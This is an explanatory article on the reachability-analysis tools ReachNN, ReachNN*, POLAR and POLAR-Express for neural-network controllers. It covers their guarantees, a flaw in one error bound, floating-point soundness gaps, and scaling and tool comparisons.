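# What Chao Huang's reachability methods for neural-network controllers guarantee, and where they stop

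## What do ReachNN and POLAR compute, and what does "verified" mean?

In a neural-network controlled system, a neural network sets the control inputs of a physical process, called the plant, at fixed intervals. The plant might be a quadrotor in flight or a car keeping its distance from the car ahead. The network is usually trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating another controller, and nobody can judge its behaviour by reading its weights. Reachability analysis uses the plant's equations and the network's weights to compute a set that contains every state the system can be in during some period. If that set contains no dangerous state, the system cannot get into danger during that period.

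Chao Huang has led or co-written four programs of this kind: ReachNN (2019), ReachNN* (2020), POLAR (2022) and POLAR-Express (2023). All four use the same scheme, which a system with two variables can illustrate.

### A system with two variables

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, take as their first example, Benchmark 1, the plant

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁,

where the prime marks a rate of change and u is the control input. With u = 0 this is an undamped oscillator, and the state circles the origin forever at a constant distance. Half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate u·x₂³, so to draw the state inward the network has to choose a u whose sign is opposite to that of x₂. The network has two hidden layers of twenty neurons each. Its activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied inside the neurons) are ReLU, which passes positive numbers through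 and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. It reads x₁ and x₂ every 0.2 time units and holds u constant until the next reading.

The system starts somewhere in the box 0.8 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.9, 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6, about one unit from the origin. The task is to show that after 35 control steps (7 time units) it is in the goal box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2, 0.05 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.3, which lies within 0.37 of the origin.

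Huang and colleagues simulate the system from 100 random points in the starting box and plot the trajectories. One bad run would disprove the property, but 100 good runs establish it only for those 100 points, and the box contains infinitely many others. Extending the result from a sampled point to its neighbours requires a limit on how fast nearby trajectories can separate, which a simulator does not provide. Random sampling can support the statistical claim that failures are rare among starting points drawn in the same way, but, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express*, it cannot show that no trajectory from the starting set ends in a collision.

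No general method can compute the reachable set exactly. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this even for a plant whose next state is simply the network's output. The proof uses the two-counter machine, a minimal computer with two whole-number counters and instructions to add one, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. It constructs a ReLU network with three inputs (the line number and the two counters), three outputs and six hidden layers, so that one pass through the network executes one instruction. Deciding whether the control loop ever reaches the line marked "stop" would therefore mean solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

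This argument needs an unlimited number of steps, whereas ReachNN and POLAR analyze only a finite number. For the trivial plant with a ReLU network and a starting set bounded by linear constraints, the finite-step question is decidable, because the states after k steps form a finite union of polyhedra. For plants like Benchmark 1, the obstacle is that the function from a starting state to a later state usually has no formula.

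Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) note in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* that, even with a time limit, reachability is undecidable for simple classes of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. They show that it becomes decidable if one tolerates a small numerical error δ. Their procedure returns either "safe", which holds exactly, or "δ-unsafe", which means that a perturbation of size δ would make the system unsafe. Huang's tools also err on the safe side by computing an over-approximation, a set certain to contain the reachable set and usually larger than it. But their reachability theorems have no equivalent of δ to limit how much larger the computed set may be.

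### Taylor models and the flowpipe loop

The tools represent sets by Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial p paired with an interval I, called the remainder. It encloses a function f over a domain D if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. For example, *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) encloses the sigmoid activation function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), for x between −0.3 and 0.125, using the polynomial 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³ and a remainder from −0.0000793 to 0.000192. The polynomial approximates the sigmoid, and the remainder is guaranteed to contain its error. Despite the name, the polynomial need not come from a Taylor series.

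Adding two of these pairs means adding their polynomials and adding their intervals. Multiplying two means multiplying the polynomials, dropping the terms above a chosen degree, and computing a new remainder that covers everything the dropped terms and old remainders could contribute. The result is again a valid enclosure, with all the accumulated error in the remainder.

The computation begins by treating the starting state as a symbol that ranges over the initial box. Then, for each control step, the program does the following:

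1. It encloses the network's output. The current state is a Taylor model in the starting state, and the program derives from it a second Taylor model, also in the starting state, for the control input that the network will choose.
2. It encloses the motion. Holding the control input constant, it follows the plant's differential equation over the control step in short time segments. Each segment yields a flowpipe, a Taylor model in the starting state and in time that contains the states the system passes through. Flow*, an existing analyser for nonlinear differential equations, does this part of the work.
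3. It evaluates the last flowpipe at its end time and takes the result as the current state for the next control step.

For Benchmark 1, the loop runs 35 times. The flowpipes together cover continuous time without gaps, so they include any brief excursion between two of the controller's readings.

Polynomials in the starting state are more complicated than an interval for each variable, but they preserve the relationship between the state and the control input. Consider a toy system with one variable x, a controller that outputs u = −x, and a plant that moves to x + u. The next state is always exactly 0. If x starts between 0.8 and 0.9, plain intervals put u between −0.9 and −0.8, and x + u between −0.1 and 0.1. This range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, so it can pair a high x with the u produced by a low x. The width doubles at every step, so after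 35 steps the interval is more than three billion units wide, although the true state has been 0 since the first step. A Taylor model represents the starting state as x₀ and the control input as −x₀, so the next state is x₀ − x₀ = 0.

Huang and colleagues saw the same thing on Benchmark 1. When they passed Flow* only an interval for the network's output, the flowpipes grew until they exceeded the tool's tolerance at 25 steps. With ReachNN's polynomials, the flowpipes stayed tight through all 35 steps and the proof succeeded.

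This solves the problem only partly, because only the polynomial is written in terms of the starting state. The remainder is still an interval, and error that gets into it can multiply just as in the toy system. Wang and colleagues also note that polynomials in many variables take a lot of computation, while methods that track only ranges can reuse well-engineered existing tools and rely on their correctness proofs.

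### Four tools and their authors

All four programs leave the differential equation to Flow*. What changed from one to the next is mainly how they enclose the network.

ReachNN treats the network as a single function. It draws a box around the current set of states, evaluates the network on an evenly spaced grid in that box, and uses those values to build a Bernstein polynomial, which can approximate any continuous function. It then bounds the gap between the polynomial and the network by comparing the two at sample points and covering the space between the points with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change per unit change of input. Because this works for any Lipschitz-continuous network, ReachNN could handle controllers that mix activation functions. Of its two main rivals in 2019, Sherlock handled only ReLU networks and Verisig only sigmoid and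 tanh. ReachNN's weakness is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten points along each axis make a hundred points for two variables and a trillion for twelve.

ReachNN* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) moved the sampling to a graphics processor, which can evaluate many points at once. It also added an optional step that trains a second network to imitate the original with a smaller Lipschitz constant, because the error bound shrinks in proportion to that constant. The resulting proof is about the second network, so the machine has to run that network instead of the original.

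POLAR works through the network layer by layer instead of using a grid. Each neuron first forms a weighted sum of its inputs, which Taylor models handle directly. It then applies an activation function of one variable, which is far easier to approximate than a function of the whole state. For each activation, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after being combined with the incoming Taylor model. This is not always the one that fits the activation function more closely. POLAR also stores remainders with the matrices that act on them and converts them into plain intervals only at the end, which slows the build-up of error from layer to layer.

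POLAR-Express processes the neurons of a layer in parallel on several processor threads and treats ReLU more precisely. ReLU is convex, so its Bernstein polynomial is never below it, and when the input can take either sign, the gap is largest at zero. ReLU is zero there, so the polynomial's value at zero is the exact error bound, and no sampling is needed. POLAR's entry to a 2022 tool competition had already used this refinement. POLAR-Express also accepts fixed formulas before and after the network, for instance to rescale its inputs or limit its output.

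Five people appear on all four papers: Huang, Jiameng Fan and Wenchao Li of Boston University, Xin Chen of the University of Dayton, and Qi Zhu of Northwestern University. Chen is also an author of Flow*. Huang, who was a postdoctoral fellow with Zhu at Northwestern, is the first of ReachNN's five authors. He is second on ReachNN*, after Fan, with a footnote that the two contributed equally. By the time of POLAR he had moved to a lectureship at Liverpool, and he is first of nine authors on its preprint. He is seventh of nine on POLAR-Express, which Yixuan Wang of Northwestern led. He took up his post at Southampton in February 2024, after all four papers. The author order suggests that he led ReachNN and POLAR, shared the lead on ReachNN*, and had a smaller part in POLAR-Express, but it cannot show who devised which proof.

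### What a "yes" covers

The guarantee behind POLAR's results is Theorem 1 of Huang and colleagues. For any starting state in the initial set and any moment in a flowpipe's time segment, evaluating the flowpipe's polynomial at that state and moment and adding the remainder gives a box that contains the system's state at that moment when it starts from that state. This is stronger than the corresponding theorem for ReachNN, which guarantees that the flowpipes together contain the reachable set. POLAR's theorem links each reachable state to its starting state, and ReachNN's guarantee about the whole set follows from that.

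The theorem holds for a particular mathematical model. The plant's equations are known and regular enough (locally Lipschitz) that each starting state has exactly one future. No noise or disturbance acts on the system. At the beginning of every control step, the controller reads the exact state and its output takes effect immediately. The initial set can include uncertainty about where the system starts, but the theorem does not cover new measurement errors at later steps. The network is feed-forward, with no memory, fixed weights, and continuous activation functions. The initial set is bounded and the number of control steps is finite. The enclosures of the network and of the differential equation must also be correct, which depends on proofs and on the quality of the code.

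POLAR turns the computed set into one of three verdicts by comparing the over-approximation at the last control step with the target set:

| Verdict | Position of the over-approximation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | entirely inside the target set | every start leads into the target |
| No | entirely outside the target set | every start misses the target |
| Unknown | partly inside, partly outside | nothing |

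For Benchmark 1, "verified" means that the model's state is in the goal box at time 7 if it starts from any point in the starting box. This doesn't establish whether the state stays there afterwards, and it restricts the route only if the user also specifies a set to avoid. In that case, every flowpipe along the way must stay clear of that set.

A single failing start is not enough for a "No." If half of the starting box led into the target and half did not, even a tool that computed the reachable set exactly would have to answer "unknown" under these rules. Fan and colleagues write that "unknown" often results from a large over-approximation. The POLAR paper also counts runs as "unknown" when a tool stopped early because its bounds exploded, while Wang and colleagues list crashes as a fourth outcome.

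An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence that a controller is unsafe. On Benchmark 1 with a tanh controller, ReachNN* returned "unknown", and POLAR later verified the property. Fan and colleagues also ran the original controller, which mixes ReLU and tanh, on a harder version of the task where the state must avoid the box 0.3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.8, −0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.4 on its way to the goal. The result was again "unknown". A retrained controller passed, but whether the original ever enters the box remains an open question.

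## Is the over-approximation really sound?

A wrong "yes" is more serious than an "unknown", because someone may deploy the controller because of it. If the model of the plant is right, a "yes" can be wrong only when the computed set omits a state that the system can reach. A method is sound if it never omits such a state.

Huang and colleagues prove that ReachNN's over-approximation is sound if Flow* encloses the solutions of the differential equation and the polynomial plus its error bound encloses the network's output at every control step. ReachNN's own mathematics addresses the second condition.

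### ReachNN's two error bounds

Both of ReachNN's error bounds use a Lipschitz constant L for the network. The program computes an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiplies these bounds together. A layer's constant is at most the norm of its weight matrix for ReLU and tanh, and a quarter of that for the sigmoid. The program tightens these bounds by considering only the inputs a layer can receive. For instance, it ignores a ReLU neuron whose input is always negative. The product is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network, though often larger than necessary.

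The first bound on the gap between the network and its Bernstein polynomial is

(L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · w,

where m is the number of inputs, dⱼ is the polynomial's degree in the j-th input, and w is the longest side of the box. The formula works because the polynomial's value at a point x is a weighted average of the network's values at the grid points, with most of the weight on those near x. In a box with sides of length 1, the average distance from x to those grid points is at most half the square root in the formula. Over that distance, the network's output can change by at most L times as much.

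The second bound comes from sampling. The program divides the box into cells, measures the gap at the centre of each cell, and takes the largest gap it finds. It then adds L times the diagonal of a cell.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the gap between the network and the polynomial can grow between sampled points, which samples alone cannot do. Every point in a cell lies within half a diagonal of the centre, so the network's output changes by at most L times half a diagonal from its value there. If the polynomial also has Lipschitz constant L, the same limit applies to it. In the worst case, the two outputs change in opposite directions, and the gap grows by L times the full diagonal. This argument covers every point in every cell, so it proves the bound even where the program took no samples.

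The second bound is usually much tighter. Suppose L = 2 on the starting box of Benchmark 1, whose sides are 0.1 long. With a polynomial of degree 3 in each variable, the first bound is 0.082. With a 100-by-100 grid, the second bound is the sampling term, 0.0028, plus whatever gap the program finds at the centres. Getting the first bound down to 0.0028 would take a polynomial of degree 2,500 in each variable.

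### A step that fails with more than one input

In their argument for the second bound, Huang and colleagues assume that the network's Lipschitz constant also holds for the polynomial. They take this from earlier work without deriving it, and the step is the same in the preprint and the journal version.

With one input, the assumption is correct. The slope of a Bernstein polynomial at any point is a weighted average of the network's slopes between neighbouring grid points. None of those slopes exceeds L, so neither does their average.

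With two inputs, it can fail. The counterexamples below come from none of the papers, but a reader can check them by hand. The first uses the function f(x, y) = min(1, √(x² + y²)) on the unit square, which is the distance from the origin, capped at 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. It is 0 at the origin and 1 at the other three corners, so its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is x + y − xy. At the origin, this polynomial has slope 1 along each axis, so its slope along the diagonal is √2. That slope combines the x-slope of f along the bottom edge of the square with its y-slope along the left edge, but f itself is never that steep.

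A tiny ReLU network has the same problem. On this square, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) equals the larger of x and y. It has Lipschitz constant 1 and the same corner values as f, so it has the same polynomial.

A theorem can survive a bad step in its proof, but with three inputs ReachNN's sampled bound can itself be too small. On the unit cube, let

κ(x, y, z) = min(1 − max(y, z), ½ + max(|x − ½|, (|x − ½| + y + z)/√3)).

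A ReLU network can compute κ exactly, because κ consists of linear functions, maxima and minima. κ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is (1 − y)(1 − z). On a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, the largest gap between the polynomial and the network at a cell centre is 0.316 and the cell diagonal is 0.173, which gives a bound of 0.489. But at the point (½, 0, 0), the polynomial is 1 and the network's output is ½, so the true gap is 0.5, which exceeds the bound. If the number of cells along each axis is even, a finer grid reduces this shortfall but never removes it. If the number is odd, some centres lie exactly at x = ½ and the bound is large enough. On an 11 × 11 × 11 grid, it is 0.516.

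A larger Lipschitz constant for the polynomial repairs the bound. Along each axis, the polynomial's slope is still an average of the network's slopes, so it is at most L. With m inputs, the polynomial's overall Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √m · L. Using this value for the polynomial and L for the network multiplies the sampling term by (1 + √m)/2, which is 1.21 for two inputs, 1.37 for three and 1.5 for four. In the three-input example, the bound rises to 0.55, which is large enough.

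None of this shows that a published verdict is wrong. ReachNN's benchmarks have two to four state variables, so the correction would increase each error bound by at most half. The program also usually overestimates L, which can offset the error. For the two-neuron network above, multiplying the layers' constants gives 2.29, well over √2. In the three-input example, overestimating L by 7% would be enough to make the bound valid. But the proof does not guarantee any such overestimate, and only a rerun with the corrected term could show whether every "yes" verdict still holds. The first bound does not use the faulty step, so it needs no correction.

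### POLAR's bounds for single neurons

POLAR avoids the problem because it approximates activation functions, which have one input each. For a general activation function, it cuts the input range into equal segments, measures the gap between the function and its approximation at the centre of each, and adds the function's Lipschitz constant times the length of a segment.

Huang and colleagues write out the argument for this case in an appendix. They state without proof that the polynomial inherits the Lipschitz constant, but the averaging argument proves it for one input. Their main text instead justifies the bound as a special case of ReachNN's theorem for many inputs, and Wang and colleagues rely only on that justification for POLAR-Express. The general theorem is false as stated, but the special case they need is true.

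In its hardest test, a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a wide starting box, POLAR selected the Bernstein polynomial, with its sampled bound, for only 3.25% of the activation functions it processed. For the rest it used a Taylor polynomial, whose remainder comes from the standard Lagrange error formula.

ReLU has no Taylor expansion around zero, where it has a kink, so there the Bernstein polynomial is essential. Take inputs from −1 to 1 and a polynomial of order 2. The grid points are −1, 0 and 1, where ReLU is 0, 0 and 1, and the polynomial is

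p(x) = ((x + 1)/2)².

The slope of p rises steadily from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end. The gap between p and ReLU widens until zero, because p climbs while ReLU is flat, and then narrows, because ReLU climbs with slope 1 and p climbs more slowly. The gap is therefore largest at zero, where p(0) = 0.25 and ReLU is 0. Since p is never below ReLU, ReLU lies between p − 0.25 and p. POLAR-Express stores this range as the polynomial p − 0.125 with a remainder of ±0.125. At x = ½, for example, the enclosure runs from 0.3125 to 0.5625, and ReLU is 0.5.

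The sampled bound would be much looser here. With ten segments, the largest gap at a segment's centre is 0.2025 and the Lipschitz term adds 0.2, so the remainder would be ±0.4025, more than three times as wide. Even with unlimited samples, it would still be looser, at ±0.25, because the sampled method allows for errors in both directions and the polynomial is never below ReLU.

### From one control step to the next

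Huang and colleagues get from single neurons to a whole run by induction on the number of control steps. Let x₀ be any starting state. At time 0, the state is exactly x₀. Suppose that at the start of some control step, evaluating the current Taylor model at x₀ gives a box that contains the true state. Each layer's weighted sums preserve this containment, and so do its activation functions, because each polynomial comes with a valid remainder. The final box therefore contains the network's actual control input.

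Flow* then starts from a box that contains both the true state and the true control input. If Flow* is correct, each flowpipe contains the true state throughout its time segment. Evaluating the last flowpipe at its end time gives a box that contains the true state at the start of the next control step, where the same argument applies. Since x₀ could have been any state in the initial set, the result holds for all of them.

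The written proof has an off-by-one mistake in a time index, but this does not affect the conclusion. The proof also holds with POLAR's symbolic remainders, because they discard none of the error. The induction guarantees that the boxes contain the true states, but it does not limit how large the boxes become.

### From the theorem to the program

These theorems are about real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, each operation can introduce a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶. To stay sound, a program has to round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, and add the rounding errors in the polynomials' coefficients to the remainder. It has to do this for both the network and the differential equation.

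Neither *POLAR* (Huang and colleagues) nor *POLAR-Express* (Wang and colleagues) mentions floating-point rounding, so the papers do not establish that the programs round outward in either part.

For many enclosures, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ would probably make no difference. POLAR's example polynomial for the sigmoid is off by at most 0.000005, and its remainder allows for errors more than fifteen times as large. The ReLU enclosure leaves no room for error, because it touches the function at zero and at both ends of the range. If the program rounds p(0) down even slightly, the enclosure misses the true value at zero. The surplus in other parts of the calculation would usually cover such a small omission, but no proof guarantees that it will.

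The theorem describes the neural-network controller as a function on real numbers, but the machine runs a floating-point version whose outputs differ slightly. A guarantee for the machine would also have to include that difference in the remainder.

An independent check would be easier if the tools saved their intermediate results. For a ReLU neuron, a short program using exact fractions could then recompute p(0) and confirm the enclosure. But the published algorithm for POLAR-Express returns the flowpipes without the enclosures of the individual neurons, so anyone who doubts a "yes" has to rerun the tool or try a different one.

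Comparing tools exposed an error in CORA, an established reachability tool that also handles neural-network controllers. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the twelve-variable quadrotor, simulated trajectories left the sets it had computed. On Benchmark 5, which has three variables, CORA's sets and its simulations both differed from those of the other tools. CORA gave no warning of the error, unlike RINO, another rival, which crashed on several benchmarks with division-by-zero errors.

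In the published version, Wang and colleagues report that they updated the results after CORA's developers confirmed an internal bug and it was fixed. In the updated results, CORA failed on the quadrotor after 20 control steps, and its verdict was "unknown". Its four results for Benchmark 5 are the same in both versions of the paper, including running times to a tenth of a second, so it is unclear whether anyone repeated those runs.

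A single trajectory that clearly leaves the computed set shows that a tool is unsound. Trajectories that stay inside are weaker evidence of soundness, because simulations that catch large errors can easily miss small ones. In the three-input example, the gap exceeds ReachNN's bound in a region so small that only about one in four million random points in the cube would land there.

The tools' verdicts can also be compared. Wang and colleagues tabulate results for 29 pairings of a plant and a controller, and POLAR-Express reaches a "yes" or a "no" on all of them. On 27, at least one of the six other tools also reaches a definite verdict, and it always matches POLAR-Express's. This is good evidence against gross errors, though the tools could agree on a verdict even if one of them had left a few states out of its sets. On two of the 27, both involving Benchmark 5, CORA is the only other tool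 to reach a verdict. No other tool reaches one on the other two of the 29 pairings, which are Benchmark 2 with a tanh controller and the twelve-variable quadrotor, the most complicated system in the table.

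## How far do the bounds hold up over time, dimension and network size?

An over-approximation can contain every reachable state and still be too wide to prove a system safe, because it also contains unsafe states. In the POLAR paper, Huang and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0, another tool that uses Taylor models, on the twelve-variable quadrotor. It took more than five hours to compute the first three control steps, and at the fourth step its remainders for the network's outputs reached 10¹⁵.

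### Time

One cause of such growth is the wrapping effect, which occurs when a program repeatedly encloses a rotated or sheared set in an upright box. If a square of half-width 1 centred on the origin is turned by 45°, its corners lie on the axes at a distance of √2, so the smallest upright box around it has half-width √2. Each time the program turns the new box by 45° and encloses it again, the half-width grows by another factor of √2. After eight turns it is 16, although eight turns of 45° return the original square to where it started. A program that multiplies the eight rotation matrices first gets the identity matrix, so its box still has half-width 1.

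In a Taylor model, the wrapping effect acts on the remainder. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming remainder by a matrix of weights, which mixes its components much as a rotation does. POLAR's symbolic remainders postpone the boxing. Let I₁ be the remainder that enters the network, Wᵢ the weight matrix of layer i, and Qᵢ a matrix holding the linear coefficients of that layer's activation polynomials. After the first layer, POLAR doesn't compute a box for Q₁W₁I₁. It stores the interval I₁ and the matrix Q₁W₁ separately. Each layer also adds a new error interval Jᵢ, which POLAR carries forward in the same way. After three layers the total error is

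J₃ + Q₃W₃J₂ + Q₃W₃Q₂W₂J₁ + Q₃W₃Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I₁,

and the program multiplies the matrices in each term before it computes a box. The price is that the running time of this step grows with the square of the number of layers, where the plain method's grows in proportion to it.

POLAR still boxes the error before putting it into the squared and cubed terms of an activation polynomial, because a matrix can carry the error only through the linear part. It also converts the whole sum into an interval at the end of each pass through the network, which discards the relationship between the error in the state and the error in the control input.

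The toy system from earlier, where u = −x and the next state is x + u, shows the effect. If the state has a remainder of ±r, so does the control input. The two errors cancel exactly, but interval arithmetic adds them and gives the next state a remainder of ±2r. Doubling at every step, a remainder of one millionth would exceed 1 after twenty steps. In a real plant, the control input usually has only a fraction of a second to act before the next reading, so the remainder can grow by much less than a factor of two per step.

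Huang and colleagues adapted symbolic remainders from an earlier method for differential equations, so a tool could also use them for the plant. The POLAR paper does not say whether Flow* carries them from one control step to the next. Even if it does, the interval that comes out of the network no longer has its matrices.

The quadrotor test gives an idea of how much error builds up in practice. Huang and colleagues switched POLAR's two main techniques on and off and measured the width of the remainder for the altitude at the fiftieth control step. With polynomials of order 4, they found:

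| Half-width of the starting box | Taylor models only | With symbolic remainders | With symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials | Running time of the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 | 270 s |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 | 304 s |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 | 396 s |
| 0.4 | did not finish | did not finish | 0.037 | 1,271 s |

Symbolic remainders made the error five to eight times smaller. They also reduced the running time, because smaller sets are easier to propagate. At a half-width of 0.2, adding them to plain Taylor models cut it from 761 to 403 seconds. Bernstein polynomials made little difference except in the last row, where the run did not finish without them, even though POLAR chose them for only a few per cent of the activations.

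The remainder grows much faster than the starting box. Widening the box from 0.05 to 0.2 multiplies the remainder by 13, and doubling the width to 0.4 multiplies it by another 46. The goal is an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06, a band 0.12 wide, and at 0.4 the remainder alone takes up almost a third of it. If the remainder were four times as wide, no proof would be possible, however good the polynomial. With polynomials of order 2 or 3, no version of the method completed the fifty steps from a box of width 0.4.

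The fifty control steps cover only five seconds of flight. Six of the twelve variables (the roll, pitch and yaw angles and their rates) start at exactly zero, so the proof allows for uncertainty in the quadrotor's starting position and velocity but does not cover a takeoff with a one-degree tilt.

A longer test comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property concerns the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so a tool has to analyze 500 control steps. Of the four participating tools, only CORA verified the property, and only for a starting box shrunk to 40% of its original width along each of the four axes, or 2.6% of its original volume.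 Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps loosen the bounds, as one would expect if a tool loses some information at every pass through the network.

### Dimension

For ReachNN, the obstacle to handling more state variables is sampling. Its sampled error bound includes a term for the space between sample points. To keep that term below a chosen value δ, the program divides the range of each input into

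L · w · √m / δ

pieces, rounded up, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, w is the width of the range and m is the number of inputs. It takes one sample per cell, so the total is this number raised to the power m.

The ReachNN paper discusses a pendulum on a cart, with four state variables that each start in a range 0.05 wide. If δ is 0.01, a value the paper uses for several benchmarks, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 14.7 needs 147 sample points per input, or about 470 million in all. A network with a constant of 874.5 needs 8,745 points per input, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ in all. At a billion samples per second, each control step would take half a second for the first network and 68 days for the second. The corrected bound is 1.5 times as large for four inputs, so it would need about five times as many samples to reach the same precision.

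Huang and colleagues computed a Lipschitz constant of 874.5 for the original controller, a five-layer ReLU network. The property to prove concerned the state after 25 control steps, but the error bound had become too large to use by the tenth. They then trained a substitute, a three-layer network with 50 neurons per layer, to fit inputs and outputs sampled from the original, with a penalty on the substitute's computed Lipschitz constant. This lowered the constant to 14.7.

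In simulation, the substitute stabilized the pendulum about as well as the original, and the sets computed for it were much tighter. The text doesn't say whether ReachNN proved the 25-step property for the substitute. As with ReachNN*, a proof would cover only that network.

ReachNN was slow even when it succeeded. On Benchmark 6, which also has four variables, it took 7,842 seconds to verify a ReLU controller that Sherlock verified in 33 seconds on the same computer. Huang and colleagues attribute the long running times mainly to the number of samples.

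POLAR has no grid over the state space, so the amount of computation it needs depends more on the length of its polynomials. A polynomial of order 4 has up to 70 terms in four variables, 210 in six and 1,820 in twelve. ReachNN's polynomials grow far faster and would have about 17 million terms in twelve variables at degree 3 in each. The quadrotor's six fixed starting values help here too. Only the other six variables range over an interval, so an order-4 polynomial in the starting state needs at most 210 terms.

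A tool can also handle a wide starting box by cutting it into smaller ones and analyzing each separately, but the number of pieces again grows exponentially with the number of variables. CROWN-Reach, a newer tool that combines a neural-network verifier with Flow*, verified the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP26 after cutting the box into 1,024 pieces. It divided three of the six uncertain variables into eight parts each, divided one into two, and left two whole. Dividing all six into eight would have produced 262,144 pieces. JuliaReach, another participant, could not verify the full box, but it did verify a box with a half-width of 0.004 instead of 0.4, which has a trillionth of the volume.

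### Network size

Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods "still do not scale well to high-dimensional cases". They name the number of state variables, the length of the control step and the number of steps as the key factors. They do not include network size, and the experiments so far suggest that it is not a key factor, at least for small networks.

The quadrotor's standard controller has twelve inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, with about 9,300 weights and biases in total. Huang and colleagues also tested POLAR on controllers with two to five layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer. A network at the top of both ranges would have about 164,000 weights and biases. They proved that the quadrotor reached the goal with every controller they tried, and they report that the running time scaled well. But these tests used a starting box with a half-width of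 only 0.05, where the remainders are tiny. They don't show whether POLAR could still handle a large network with a box eight times as wide.

Most of the running time still goes to the network. When Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express on the quadrotor with a single thread, the network took 809 of 1,007 seconds. With twelve threads, it took 317 of 529 seconds. The time for the plant's equations barely changed, so adding more threads would soon bring little benefit. On the smallest benchmarks, the overhead of managing the threads made the program slower.

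How a network was trained can matter more than how many neurons it has. The cart-pendulum's substitute controller has 150 neurons in its listed layers and the original has 106, yet the substitute was far easier to analyze. An ARCH-COMP26 benchmark, in which a robot has to steer around an obstacle, allows a more direct comparison because its two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the developers computed each training update from a set of possible states instead of a single point. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

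All of these networks are smaller than those used in other applications. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and tools that analyze a network without a plant can handle some larger ones. A closed loop is harder because the tool has to analyze the network again at every control step, carrying over the error from the previous step.

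### Comparisons with other tools

The most detailed comparison that includes POLAR-Express is by its own developers. Wang and colleagues ran seven tools on one six-core computer, with a graphics card for the tools that could use it. They adjusted each tool's settings to make the computed sets similar in size, then compared running times. In the preprint's table, POLAR-Express was the fastest tool to reach a verdict on 20 of the 29 pairings of a plant and a controller, counting the quicker of its single-thread and twelve-thread runs. CORA or RINO was faster on the other nine. On one of these, a six-variable task of controlling a rigid body's orientation, CORA took 1.9 seconds and POLAR-Express took 8.6.

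Differences of this size are weak evidence about the underlying methods, because running time depends so heavily on settings and code. Wang and colleagues state that for controllers without ReLU, the single-threaded POLAR-Express is exactly the same as POLAR. Yet on the rigid-body task, the POLAR paper gives a running time of 194 seconds, while the single-threaded POLAR-Express took 10.6 seconds. Both papers describe a six-core 2.20 GHz Intel i7 with 16 GB of memory. Results also depend on which run is timed. JuliaReach by default reports its second run, after a warm-up, but Wang and colleagues timed the first. They found that memory allocation took up most of that time, which explains why JuliaReach needed between 16 and 21 seconds for nearly every small benchmark.

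ARCH-COMP avoids some of these problems because each tool's developers choose its settings and all tools now run on the same server. The developers also write the report, so it is more a joint exercise than an independent one. POLAR and CORA both joined in 2022, when four tools attempted ten benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, 2022). CORA has taken part every year since, but neither POLAR nor POLAR-Express appears in the four later editions, so there is no recent comparison of POLAR with its rivals on equal hardware.

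The quadrotor allows a partial comparison, because the competition uses the same starting box, goal region and number of control steps as the POLAR paper. In 2026, CORA verified it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach, with its 1,024 pieces, in 3,466 seconds. These runs used a server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory, so their times can't be compared with the 529 seconds that POLAR-Express took on six cores.

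The verdicts can still be compared, and they agree. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, only POLAR-Express could verify the quadrotor, but two more tools have since verified it. CROWN-Reach uses Flow* for the plant, so its plant computation could share an error with POLAR's, but CORA has its own code for both the plant and the network.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simple combination of Flow* with α,β-CROWN, the network verifier on which CROWN-Reach builds. The combination passed on only a range for the control input and failed on the quadrotor after three steps. CROWN-Reach passes on linear bounds on the control input that depend on the state, and it completes all fifty steps when the box is cut into pieces. This supports the case for preserving the relationship between state and control input. POLAR writes its sets in terms of the starting state, but CORA uses polynomial zonotopes,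 which are sets described by polynomials in auxiliary variables. CORA's result shows that POLAR's representation is not the only one that can handle a system of this size.

Other benchmarks have the same name but pose different problems. POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified a spacecraft-docking problem in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown" for docking in ARCH-COMP26. The spacecraft in Wang and colleagues' version starts in a square 2 metres wide with a known velocity. In ARCH-COMP26, the square is 36 metres wide and each component of the velocity can be anything from −0.28 to 0.28 metres per second.

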